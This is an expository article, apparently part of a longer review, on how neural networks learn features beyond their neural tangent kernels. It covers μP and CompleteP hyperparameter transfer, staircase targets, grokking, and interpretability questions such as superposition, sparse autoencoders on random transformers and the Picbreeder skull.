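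### Word analogies and handwritten characters

Yang and Hu tested the new limit on two tasks that depend on reusing learned features. The first was Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it in text. These lists are then used to complete analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". The second task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and the model had to recognize new characters from a handful of labelled examples. For this task, Yang and Hu trained with a version of MAML, a method for finding initial weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few training steps.

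On both tasks, the infinite-width feature-learning network outperformed the NTK baselines and finite-width networks. The finite-width networks came closer to its performance as they got wider. In plots of the Word2Vec representations, American cities and states are mixed together at random for the NTK, partly separated for a network of width 64, and clearly separated for the infinite-width feature-learning network.

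The failure on Word2Vec follows from the theory, because the test discards the output layer and uses the hidden representation, which in the kernel regime is still the random initial one. The Omniglot result is more informative, because MAML keeps the output layer and a kernel method could in principle have benefited from training.

However, the infinite-width networks in both experiments were linear. Yang and Hu relied on a shortcut that exists only for linear networks. An infinitely wide linear μP network with one hidden layer behaves exactly like a finite one that has as many hidden units as inputs and outputs combined and starts from special, non-random weights. The experiments show that a feature-learning limit can beat a kernel on these tasks, but they don't test the limit of a deep nonlinear network.

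### No formula for the end of training

The shortcut was necessary because the feature-learning limit has no formula like the NTK's, which gives the trained network directly from the initial kernel. Theorists instead have to follow the limit through every step of training.

The simplest case has one hidden layer, no nonlinearity and a single number x as input. At any time, each unit's two weights are mixtures of the two random weights it started with:

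aᵢ = A × (initial aᵢ) + B × (initial wᵢ)

wᵢ = C × (initial aᵢ) + D × (initial wᵢ)

The numbers A, B, C and D are the same for all units, so they describe the whole infinite network, whose output is f = (AC + BD)x. They start at 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the output starts at 0. With x = 1 and target y, each step adds η(y − f) times (C, D) to (A, B), and η(y − f) times the old (A, B) to (C, D). The output grows as each unit's two weights, initially independent, become correlated.

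When the steps are small, these rules imply that the average squared activation ends at √(1 + y²), where y is the target. It stays at its initial value of 1 if the target is 0, but rises to 1.41 for a target of 1 and 3.16 for a target of 3. The similarity measure now depends on the targets, so nobody can compute it before training.

With a nonlinearity, four numbers are not enough, and one must track a whole distribution. A second hidden layer adds a further difficulty because gradient descent uses the matrix between the two hidden layers twice, once to compute the output and once, transposed, to compute the gradients. The activations therefore become correlated with the random matrix that multiplies them, and the equations need a correction for this. In Yang and Hu's equations for such a network, each step contains a sum over all earlier steps. Their general method, called *Tensor Programs*,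 is to write the entire training computation as a sequence of matrix multiplications and nonlinearities, then apply fixed rules to find the distribution of each list of numbers. The method is mechanical, but it produces a long recursion that a person can seldom understand by inspection.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

μP can be useful to people who never compute its limit. Before training a model, engineers must choose *hyperparameters* such as the learning rate and the spread of the initial weights, and trying many values on a large model is expensive. In the standard scaling, the best learning rate falls as the model gets wider. In μP, training proceeds similarly at different widths, so the best settings should be similar too. Simon and colleagues reproduce results from Yang and colleagues (2022), who trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on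 Wikipedia text. The best learning rate drifted with width in the standard scaling and stayed nearly constant in μP.

An engineer can therefore tune a narrow model and reuse the settings on a wide one. According to *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024), this works for the learning rate and its schedule, the variance of the initial weights and the layer multipliers. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes extensive use of the method in ordinary dense models and experiments with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks on each input. It also cites evidence that the transfer works mainly early in training, and that engineers have to adjust weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) to make it last longer.

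The theory doesn't fully explain why transfer works as well as it does. It implies only that the best settings eventually converge as the width grows, but transfer is useful only if they converge at widths that are practical to train. Simon and colleagues mention early evidence that a few properties of the weight updates stabilize quickly and largely determine the best settings.

Extending the idea to depth was harder. A transformer with L layers passes along a running list of numbers, to which each layer adds a contribution:

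new h = h + L^(−α) F(h)

If the multiplier is too large, the contributions accumulate as the model gets deeper. The two leading candidates for α were ½ and 1. Yang and colleagues had argued earlier that no α would let hyperparameters truly transfer across depth, although ½ worked best in practice.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for α = 1, using reasoning similar to the scaling argument for width. For L layers to produce a total change of order one in the final result, each can contribute about 1/L. If the multiplier is L^(−1/2), F changes by only about L^(−1/2), so every layer of a very deep model stays close to its linearization. If the multiplier is 1/L, F changes by an amount of order one. Dey and colleagues call the scaling with α = 1 *CompleteP* because every layer keeps learning nonlinear features as both width and depth grow.

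The first tests used models with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens (word fragments). Only with α = 1 did the best learning rate and initial spread of the weights stay the same across depths. When training data increased in proportion to model size, the choice of learning rate mattered much less, but CompleteP still reached the lowest loss without retuning. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8 percent less computation than μP to reach the same loss when each method used its best model shape, and 34.4 percent less in a model with 179 layers.

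Results with CompleteP also cast doubt on the common rule of thumb that a transformer should be about 100 times as wide as it is deep. That rule came from experiments with the standard scaling, which puts deep models at a disadvantage. With CompleteP, models only about 10 times as wide as deep still performed close to the best.

Several of the researchers, including both lead authors, work at Cerebras, which makes AI chips, and they ran all the experiments on its hardware. The models are small by current standards, so the savings may not carry over to the largest ones. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) has since adapted the method to Scion, a newer training algorithm. Simon and colleagues still consider it unclear which of the two depth limits is more important to study.

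### Do real networks resemble the limit?

A successful transfer of learning rates is indirect evidence that networks of different widths train alike. Vyas and colleagues (2023) tested this directly by training μP networks of several widths on image classification, with millions of training examples, and on Wikipedia text. Atanasov and colleagues, several of whom worked on that study, report that beyond a certain width the loss curves coincided throughout training. The outputs on a single random test example also agreed across widths, which is stronger evidence because two models can have the same loss and make different mistakes. The similarities between inputs in the last hidden layer of an image classifier agreed too, as did the distribution of activations in a language model.

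Networks in the NTK scaling did not approach their own limit at these sizes. In a separate demonstration on CIFAR-10, Atanasov and colleagues widened a 64-channel convolutional network using each scaling. Test loss rose with width under the NTK scaling and fell under μP. The feature-learning limit is therefore the better model of a large network, at least one scaled according to μP. The comparison is mostly between finite networks of different widths, though, because the infinite limit of a realistic transformer is so difficult to follow through training.

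The narrower networks still differed from the wide ones in two ways. Their results depended on the random initialization, an effect that averaging the outputs of several networks removes. But even after averaging, they performed worse than wider networks, and this systematic error accounted for most of the performance gap.

Simon and colleagues propose a general version of this picture, called the *Discretization Hypothesis*. It holds that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere with a grid of cells. Finite size saves money and data but typically makes the network worse. They acknowledge that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that engineers could not obtain in any other way. The results on narrow networks fit the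 hypothesis, but they cover only width.

It is also unclear which infinite network a large language model approximates. Yang and Hu's theorems assume a fixed number of training steps as width goes to infinity. But developers usually increase the training data along with model size, and Simon and colleagues note that a real model's width is much smaller than the size of its dataset. They suspect that theorists will need limits in which width and data grow together, since an infinitely wide network with a fixed dataset can fit every example perfectly and can't reproduce the steady improvement developers see as models grow.

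## What learning features gains over a kernel

The kernel regime gives theorists an exact formula for the trained network, but that network often predicts worse than one whose features adapt. How much worse depends on the task. Fixed features cost a wide network half a percentage point on handwritten digits and about 18 points on photographs of snakes, and for some targets that mathematicians have constructed, they multiply the necessary data by ten thousand. (The kernels in these comparisons don't depend on the targets, although some other kernel machines do adapt their kernel.)

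### Targets with one relevant direction

Suppose that each input x is a list of 100 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The target depends only on z = u · x, where u is an unknown direction of length 1:

y = (z² − 1)/2 + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/(4√3)

If u were known, the only remaining task would be to fit a curve in one variable. Without u, the target is some polynomial of degree 4 in 100 variables, which has about 4.6 million coefficients.

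The NTK of a two-layer network depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so it treats all directions alike. It can't concentrate on u, and needs enough data to fit the polynomial in every direction. For d input numbers and degree p, the number of examples needed grows as d^p, which here is 100⁴ = 10⁸, ignoring constants. With between 10⁴ and 10⁸ examples, the theory predicts that a kernel method learns the first term of the target and misses the second, which accounts for half of the variance.

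Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved that a two-layer network can learn such targets from about d²r + dr^p examples, where r is the number of relevant directions. With r = 1, this is 10,000 + 100, or about 10⁴. (They take the kernel's 10⁸ from earlier work by Ghorbani and others.)

Their training procedure has two stages. The network's output starts at zero, and the first stage is a single large step on the hidden weights. Because the output is zero, the update to a unit with initial weights w is proportional to the average of yx over the examples on which the unit is active. This average is approximately

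Hw / √(2π)

where H is the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over inputs. For the target above, H is 1 along u and 0 in every other direction, so Hw = (u · w)u. Every unit's update therefore points along u or directly away from it. Weight decay in the same step cancels the initial weights, and afterwards all the units respond almost only to u · x. The second stage gives the units random constant terms, so that they switch on at different values of u · x, and trains only the output weights. It is a kernel method too, but it works in one dimension instead of 100.

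The first stage needs most of the data. For a random unit vector w in d dimensions, u · w is only about 1/√d in size, or 0.1 when d = 100. The average over n examples has a random error of length about √(d/n), which shrinks to the size of the signal when n reaches about d², or 10,000 when d = 100.

The target needs its quadratic term because that term makes H point to u. More generally, H must have rank r to reveal all the relevant directions. If the target were the degree-4 term alone, H would be zero. Damian and colleagues show that for some polynomials of this kind, any gradient-based training would need about d^(p/2) examples, which is a million for degree p = 6 and d = 100 inputs. They acknowledge that the step from their formal bound to a number of examples is heuristic.

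The advantage also shrinks as the number of relevant directions grows. With ten, the formula gives 1.1 million examples, still far below 10⁸. A bigger limitation is that the proof assumes the layers are trained one after the other, whereas practitioners train them together. Damian and colleagues tested the target above with 10 inputs instead of 100. Their network learned it almost perfectly with 100 hidden units, while the NTK and a network with a frozen first layer learned only the quadratic term.

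### Features that lead to other features

Simple terms can also help a network find complicated ones over a longer training run. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, considered inputs made of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and compared two targets that depend on three of them:

x₁x₂x₃

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The learner doesn't know which three inputs matter. Any method with fixed features needs at least on the order of d³ examples to learn either target. A two-layer network in the mean-field scaling can learn the second target, but not the first, with on the order of d examples.

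In the second target, x₁ alone is correlated with the output, so the hidden weights on x₁ grow first. Once some units respond to x₁, gradient descent can learn the product x₁x₂, and then x₁x₂x₃. Gradient descent can't start this way on the first target, because no single input or product of two inputs is correlated with it.

Abbe and colleagues generalize this to the rule that it must be possible to order the products in the target so that each adds at most one new input. They prove that the rule is necessary for learning the target with on the order of d examples, and sufficient apart from rare exceptions. However, the rule depends on the setting. Damian and colleagues point out that two-layer networks can learn a noisy version of XOR, the product of two inputs, with on the order of d examples, although XOR breaks the rule. They attribute the rule's failure to hidden weights that start at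 zero.

A realistic target probably has many features of unequal importance. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) calculated how well the best possible learner could do when a "teacher" network with many hidden units generates the targets. As the amount of data grows, the teacher's features abruptly become learnable one at a time, in order of importance. If the teacher's output weights fall off as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, four times as much data makes twice as many features learnable and halves the error, until all the features are learnable. Student networks trained with Adam came close to the best possible performance if they had about as many units as there were learnable features, but wider students overfitted. The derivation is heuristic, though simulations agree with it. Nguyen and Barbier don't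 calculate what a kernel would achieve.

### Accuracy on images

Networks also outperform their kernels on standard image datasets, which were not designed to be hard for kernels. In the 2021 discussion under *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, the post's author cited accuracy gaps of 0.5 points on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on a subset of ImageNet containing photographs of ten kinds of snake. He took them as a sign that feature learning matters more on harder tasks. The figures match those in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (Samarin, Roth and Belius, 2020), which compared two older image classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet, with their linearized versions.

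| Images and network | Width | Gap in test accuracy (points) | Linearized (%) | Ordinary training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | Standard | 6.0 | 93.2 | 99.2 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 60 times standard | 0.5 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | Standard | 20.2 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 60 times standard | 13.2 | 65.6 | 78.8 |
| Snakes, AlexNet | Standard | 18.6 | 35.2 | 53.8 |
| Snakes, AlexNet | 4 times standard | 17.8 | 39.2 | 57.0 |

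The quoted gaps are for the widened networks. At standard width, the gap on snakes is slightly smaller than the one on CIFAR-10, so the progression from 0.5 to 13 to 18 partly reflects that AlexNet was widened only fourfold. The snake results also come from single runs and 500 test images, so a one-point difference between gaps means little. MNIST is clearly easier for the kernel than the other two datasets, but the table doesn't support a finer ranking.

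The linearized networks also did badly on their own training data. At standard width, they classified only 43 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, against 92 percent for the ordinary LeNet, which has the same number of weights. To fit the data exactly, the linearized LeNet would have to satisfy 500,000 equations, one for each of ten outputs on 50,000 images, with only about 60,000 weights. Part of the gap therefore arises because the linearized network has too few usable features to fit the data.

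An infinitely wide network doesn't run out of features in this way, and its kernel does better. Samarin and colleagues list a result by Arora and others in which the infinite-width kernel of a 21-layer convolutional network reached 77.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 6 points below the corresponding finite network's 83.3 percent. But according to Damian and colleagues, the kernel falls more than 20 points behind a deep network trained with the best regularization methods of the time.

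Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared how quickly the error falls as training data increase. Their task was to tell dogs from horses in small synthetic photographs. In each case, the test error was roughly proportional to n^(−β), where n is the number of training images:

| Model | β | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
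|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| NTK of the finite network at initialization | 0.185 | 42 times |

If these trends continue, the network's advantage will grow without limit as the amount of data increases. The ranking stayed the same when Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate, the optimization method and the width. They used the NTK scaling throughout, so a wide enough network would have to match its kernel. They saw the start of this convergence with 4,000 training images, where widening the network first lowered its test error and then raised it towards the kernel's.

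Vyas and colleagues also tried replacing the initial kernel with one computed from a trained network. This kernel performed about as well as the network when both used the same training images. But when they computed the kernel after training on 16,000 or 64,000 images and then kept it fixed, its error fell more slowly than the network's as they added data. The network was still finding better features at every dataset size they tried. They claim only that such cases exist, and this is an easy task with two classes. The result is still a more serious problem for kernel theory than a gap of a few points, because the theory predicts the wrong rate of improvement.

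### Reusing an earlier task

Practitioners often pretrain a network on a large dataset and then fine-tune it on a small one. The forum post argues that a network in the kernel regime can gain very little from this. Pretraining does not change its kernel, so it affects fine-tuning only through the function that fine-tuning starts from.

In the first section's example of three points on a line, a kernel method fitted the targets 0, 3 and 0 at positions 0, 1 and 2. Suppose a new task has a single training example, with target 0 at position 0. The old function is already correct there, so training changes nothing and the prediction at position 1 remains 3. That prediction is correct if the new task resembles the old one. But if the new task is the old one with its sign reversed, the correct value is −3 and the prediction is off by 6. A kernel method that started from zero would have been off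 by only 3. A network with a learned feature for "close to position 1" could use that feature in both cases and would only have to learn the sign of one output weight.

The post gives the example of two tasks that both involve eyes. Its author argues that a fixed kernel can transfer something useful between them only if eyes correlate with the output in the same way in both. He had first written that such a kernel can't transfer at all, but weakened the claim after a reader objected. He also admitted that he had no experimental proof that this weak kind of transfer can't explain why fine-tuning works.

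Damian and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the hidden units respond only to the relevant directions after a first stage of training on about d²r examples. The network can then learn any other polynomial of degree p in those directions, including the original target with its sign reversed, by retraining only its output weights on about r^p new examples. This number doesn't depend on d. In their experiment, the new target was a cubic that is hard to learn from scratch. A few new examples were enough to make progress if the network had first trained on at least d² examples of a related target. If it had trained on d or fewer, it needed about d³ new examples, as a kernel does.

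One reply on behalf of kernels is that a Gaussian process can pass on more than a starting function. One conditions the process on the old dataset and uses the resulting distribution, the *posterior*, as the prior for the new task. The posterior has its own kernel:

K(x, x′) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x′)

where X stands for the old training inputs. So the measure of similarity does change between tasks. But the old targets don't appear in this formula, so any two tasks with the same inputs leave the same kernel behind. What the process learned from the targets is contained entirely in its average prediction, which is the old function again.

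Conditioning on two datasets in turn is also equivalent to conditioning on both at once, which treats all the targets as coming from a single function. This makes sense when the new dataset is more data from the old task, but when the sign is reversed, it works worse than ordinary kernel training. After the first task, the posterior in the example fixes the value at position 1 at 3, and no new data could change it unless the model allows for noise. The reply is correct that transfer doesn't strictly require feature learning, but it doesn't explain how a network could reuse what it has learned about eyes for a different purpose.

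The forum discussion also raised an apparent counterexample, a study by Maddox and others that used an NTK for transfer. They first trained the network in the ordinary way, then computed the kernel from the trained weights. They remarked in a footnote that the training was unnecessary in theory but helped in practice to learn good representations. The kernel transferred well because it contained features that gradient descent had already learned.

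### Grokking

The networks in the examples so far either learn features or don't, but in *grokking*, a network seems to train at first without learning features and then learn them later. It fits its training data almost perfectly while its test accuracy stays near chance, and generalizes only after much more training.

The standard example is addition modulo a number such as 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trains on some of the 12,769 pairs of numbers and must predict the answers for the rest. It receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no information about their order or size.

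A kernel computed from random initial weights is badly suited to this task. In a very wide network, the similarity between two pairs depends only on which symbols they share, so the pair (3, 5) is no more similar to (2, 6), which has the same sum, than to (50, 70). A network can use such features to memorize the training pairs but has little basis for answering pairs it has not seen.

The solution that generalizes treats the numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, summarize how a small transformer does this, according to earlier work by Nanda and others. The network represents a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω is a multiple of 2π/113, and represents b in the same way. It then combines them using the trigonometric identities

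cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb)

Adding 113 to a + b leaves both values unchanged, because it adds a whole number of turns around the circle. The output layer can score each possible answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With ω = 2π/113, a neighbouring answer still scores 0.998, but adding the scores for several values of ω separates the answers more clearly. These sines and cosines are called Fourier features, and researchers have also recovered them from the NTK of a trained network.

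Kumar and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a move from the kernel regime to feature learning. The network first fits the training data using its initial features. If these suit the task poorly, it doesn't generalize until its features have changed, which happens slowly if training is lazy. The delay should therefore depend on the output scale α and on how well the initial kernel matches the targets. Vyas and colleagues saw a brief version of the first phase in ordinary training on dogs and horses. For about the first 140 updates, the network behaved like its linearized version and its kernel hardly improved.

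Two papers from 2026 complicate this account. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measured the representation and the output layer separately. They trained small networks on modular addition and two other tasks known for grokking, and tracked how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes after the last hidden layer was randomly projected to fewer dimensions. This measure improved gradually from early in training. It would have stayed flat until the network began to generalize if the features had been fixed until then. Depending on the task and architecture, roughly 20 to 80 percent of the total improvement on training inputs, and 5 to 50 percent on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise.

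Meanwhile, the output layer was learning in directions that favoured the training examples. This bias was largest after the network had fitted its training data, faded as the network began to generalize, and was much smaller in runs without grokking. Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation improves throughout, but more slowly than the output layer adapts to the training data. Their evidence rules out a strict version of the earlier account, in which features don't change at all before generalization. But the two accounts are almost the same where only 5 percent of the improvement on test inputs comes early.

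Chou and colleagues also examined a supposed case of grokking on MNIST, which other researchers had produced by making the initial weights more than four times larger than usual and training on only 1,000 images. Before test accuracy rose, the representation got worse by both their measure and a linear probe, so a large change in activations isn't necessarily an improvement. With ordinary initial weights and more data, the delay in test accuracy disappeared. They therefore regard this case as an artifact of the training method.

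Singh and colleagues question the use of α to control laziness. Experimenters who multiply the output by α also divide the learning rate by α², which is the right correction for squared error and plain gradient descent. But transformers usually train with AdamW, a version of Adam that largely cancels changes in the size of the gradients. Dividing the learning rate by α² therefore makes the updates too small, and in common implementations it also weakens the weight decay. With α = 10, the updates and the weight decay both become 100 times smaller. Either change delays generalization even if laziness plays no part.

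Singh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on modular addition and found that larger values of α delayed generalization when they rescaled the learning rate in this way, but sped it up when they kept the learning rate fixed. The features also kept changing throughout training. These results are good evidence that not every delay in a transformer is a period of lazy training. They don't refute Kumar and colleagues' theory in the setting where it was developed, a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent to fit polynomials.

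Small changes in architecture also had large effects on how soon the network generalized. *Layer normalization* is a standard operation that rescales a list of activations to a common size. While memorizing, a transformer without layer normalization relied heavily on the overall size of the activations entering its final nonlinear block, so setting their length to 1 sharply raised the training loss. Normalizing these activations throughout training made the network generalize much sooner. Singh and colleagues compared four main versions of the transformer, three with layer normalization in different places and one without it. The four versions took very different amounts of time to generalize, but all ended up with Fourier features.

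## Changed activations and readable concepts are different things

Training at first made the representation worse in Chou and colleagues' MNIST network, while transformers learned to do modular addition using sines and cosines. Both count as feature learning under the theorists' minimal definition, but only the sines and cosines are the kind of feature an interpretability researcher is looking for.

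The word "feature" covers three notions here:

- *changed activations*, which differ after training from what they were at initialization;
- *useful changes*, which let the network predict better than it could have with its initial features;
- *readable concepts*, which are directions in activation space that a person can name and that the model uses to produce its output.

A useful change has to be a change, but otherwise none of these guarantees another.

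### Strength and quality

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, call the amount of change the *strength* of feature learning and its benefit the *quality* of the features. They measure quality by a gap:

Δ(m) = (test error of the network's NTK) − (test error of the network)

where both learn from the same m examples. On staircase targets like those of Abbe and colleagues, the gap opens at about 1,000 examples, and beyond that the network's error is orders of magnitude lower. On CIFAR-10, the errors of a convolutional network and its kernel fell at similar rates up to about 10,000 images.

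The team trained networks with true labels and with shuffled ones to test whether measures of strength also track quality. A network can memorize shuffled labels but can't learn anything from them that helps on new data, so a measure of quality should differ between the two sets of networks.

One common measure of strength is how far the NTK moves during training. On CIFAR-10, it moved about as much with shuffled labels as with true ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the kernel predicted about as well as the network in that experiment, even with true labels. The staircase targets are a better test, and on them the NTK moved more with true labels once the network had about 3,000 examples. But when the team rescaled the network's output by a factor of 100, that difference disappeared, although they report that the test error hardly changed.

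Another measure is the number of main patterns in the last hidden layer's kernel needed to make up 95 percent of the trained function. A small number indicates strong feature learning. On both tasks, this count failed to distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on shuffled labels. This is understandable, because a network that memorizes shuffled labels also benefits from a last layer in which those labels are the main pattern.

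The infinitely wide linear network with a single input number, from the discussion of feature-learning limits, shows the problem in a simple case. After training, its average squared activation is √(1 + y²), where y is the target. This is about 1.41 for a target of either 1 or −1, so the activations grow by the same amount whether the label is correct or has the wrong sign.

A network can also generalize well with almost no change if its initial kernel suits the task. The gap would then be close to zero even though the features are good, because it measures improvement over the starting point. The gap is also a single number for the whole network, so it can't show what any part of the network represents.

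### The same kernel with different units

Suppose a layer has two units, and its activations are (1, 0) on a photograph of a cat and (0, 1) on a photograph of a car. One unit detects cats and the other cars. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes the activations to (0.71, 0.71) for the cat and (−0.71, 0.71) for the car, so each unit now responds to both photographs. But both vectors still have length 1 and meet at a right angle, so the kernel is unchanged. Each photograph still has similarity 1 with itself and 0 with the other.

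The output can stay the same too. If we rotate the next layer's weights as well, from (2, −1) to (2.12, 0.71), the layer still outputs 2 for the cat and −1 for the car.

Two networks with the same kernel can differ in whether a person can read their units, so we can't use a theory stated purely in terms of kernels to determine which units are readable. Yang and Hu's theorem rules out training that only rotates the activations, at least for the scalings and the infinite-width limit they studied, but this doesn't solve the problem.

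Some layers do restrict rotation. A ReLU acts on each unit separately and can't output negative numbers such as −0.71, so the individual units in a ReLU layer have a special status. This may partly explain why InceptionV1 has single units that detect curves. The running list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer doesn't go through a ReLU, so there is less reason to expect its individual entries to mean anything.

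The kernel, which contains the similarities between all inputs, still determines their activations up to a rotation or reflection. After the rotation in the example, the direction (0.71, 0.71) still has strength 1 on the cat and 0 on the car, so the cat feature still exists, but it no longer lines up with a single unit. A researcher may still find it by looking for directions instead of units.

### More features than units

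Rotation can hide a feature from someone who inspects single units. If a layer has two units and two features at right angles, some rotation will line each feature up with its own unit again. No rotation can do this for every feature in superposition, when a layer holds more features than it has units.

For example, two units can hold three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The layer adds up the directions of the features present, and a weighted sum gives each feature's strength, as before.

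| Features present | Activations | Strength read for A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, a ReLU in the next layer can remove the negative readings and recover the feature exactly. When two are present, both are recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, none is recovered. This is why superposition requires *sparse* features, few of which occur on the same input. Language probably suits superposition well, since any one sentence is about very few of the things a model has learned to represent.

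At least one unit will respond to more than one feature no matter how we rotate these three directions. This is why interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries usually contain many more directions than there are units. Rotating all the activations would just rotate the directions in the dictionary.

One can also calculate how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. Göring and colleagues adapt a formula for this from the 2022 paper on superposition by Elhage and colleagues:

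Dᵢ = |vᵢ|² / Σⱼ (v̂ᵢ · vⱼ)²

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i and v̂ᵢ is vᵢ scaled to length 1. For three directions 120 degrees apart, D = 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = ⅔, so the three features share the two dimensions equally. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1.

Göring and colleagues tested this quantity as another measure of feature learning, in networks of four layers and 2,000 units per layer. With 20,000 examples and true labels, a few important features had their own dimensions in the first layer and the rest were near zero, as one would hope. This pattern didn't appear with shuffled labels. In the last layer, however, the shuffled labels produced the tidy pattern and the true labels a diffuse one. Judging the networks by the tidiness of their last layer would have been misleading, because the test loss was 6.4 with shuffled labels and 0.0000002 with true labels.

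### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders often produce tens of thousands of directions, far too many for people to examine, so researchers automate the work. They collect passages on which a direction is active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the direction is active on marked words in new passages. If its judgments are accurate, the description and the direction both get a high interpretability score.

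Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to both trained networks and networks that had learned nothing. They used several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters: the trained model, the model before its first training step, and models whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. For each version, they trained sparse autoencoders on activations at various layers and scored 100 randomly chosen directions per autoencoder.

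The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and others, who found that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. Another group had found that, on chess games, sparse autoencoders extract far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs from chess because its meaningful units, such as unusual words, are already sparse, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork may not be rare.

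If the input is already a sum of a few feature directions, a random network can preserve this structure. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of feature strengths, mostly zero, and D is a matrix of their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the strengths the same. In a random transformer, the word "river" produces a similar arbitrary pattern of activations wherever it occurs. A sparse autoencoder can find this pattern, and a language model can accurately describe it as "the word river".

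A control experiment supports this explanation. When the team fed the trained model new random numbers each time a word occurred, so that two occurrences of "river" had different inputs, the scores fell to near chance. But preservation may not be the only cause. In toy experiments, small random networks also made their inputs look sparser than they were, even when the inputs were noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

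A high average score is thus weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found anything the model learned, and it is hard to interpret without a random network's score for comparison. The study also measured how widely a direction's activity is spread over different tokens, which did distinguish the trained model from the random networks. Directions in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in the trained model the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. This measure isn't sufficient by itself, because the control with random inputs also had a wide spread.

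Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders may find more in trained models than in random ones. Their result also has little bearing on experiments that intervene on a feature. For instance, Solinsky and Pakhomov couldn't have turned plural verbs into singular ones in a random network, because it doesn't produce correct verbs. A person can name a direction in an untrained model, such as "the word river", but the model doesn't use it for anything.

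### A tidy skull and an untidy one

Learning may be unnecessary for nameable directions, and *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that even successful learning isn't sufficient for them. Its main example is a pair of networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel draws the picture. Drawing each hidden unit's activations in the same way shows everything that the unit does.

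The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received a new generation drawn by slightly mutated networks. Mutations could change the weights and also add units and connections. Visitors had no set target and followed whatever looked interesting. For the other skull, the team took the Picbreeder network's architecture, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the first picture, and the result looks identical.

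The two networks have little in common internally. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the 12 layers before the trained network's output, the hidden units show irregular patterns, with no symmetry until the final picture. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while every such change in the trained network distorts the picture with no obvious meaning.

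Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured* because it handles the two sides of the skull separately when one mechanism would do, and *entangled* because properties that should be independent affect one another. The network started from random weights and learned to draw a skull, so its activations presumably changed a lot, and the changes were clearly useful.

The team consider it unlikely that the trained network has units for eyes and mouth that are merely rotated, as in the rotation example, because many of the hidden patterns contain fine, arbitrary detail that doesn't resemble any part of a skull. They also looked at the main directions of variation in the activations, which a rotation of the units wouldn't affect. This check could miss features in superposition, so a second check that doesn't depend on choosing the right directions in activation space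 is useful. When they changed the weights along random directions instead of one at a time, the trained skull still fell apart, while the Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways.

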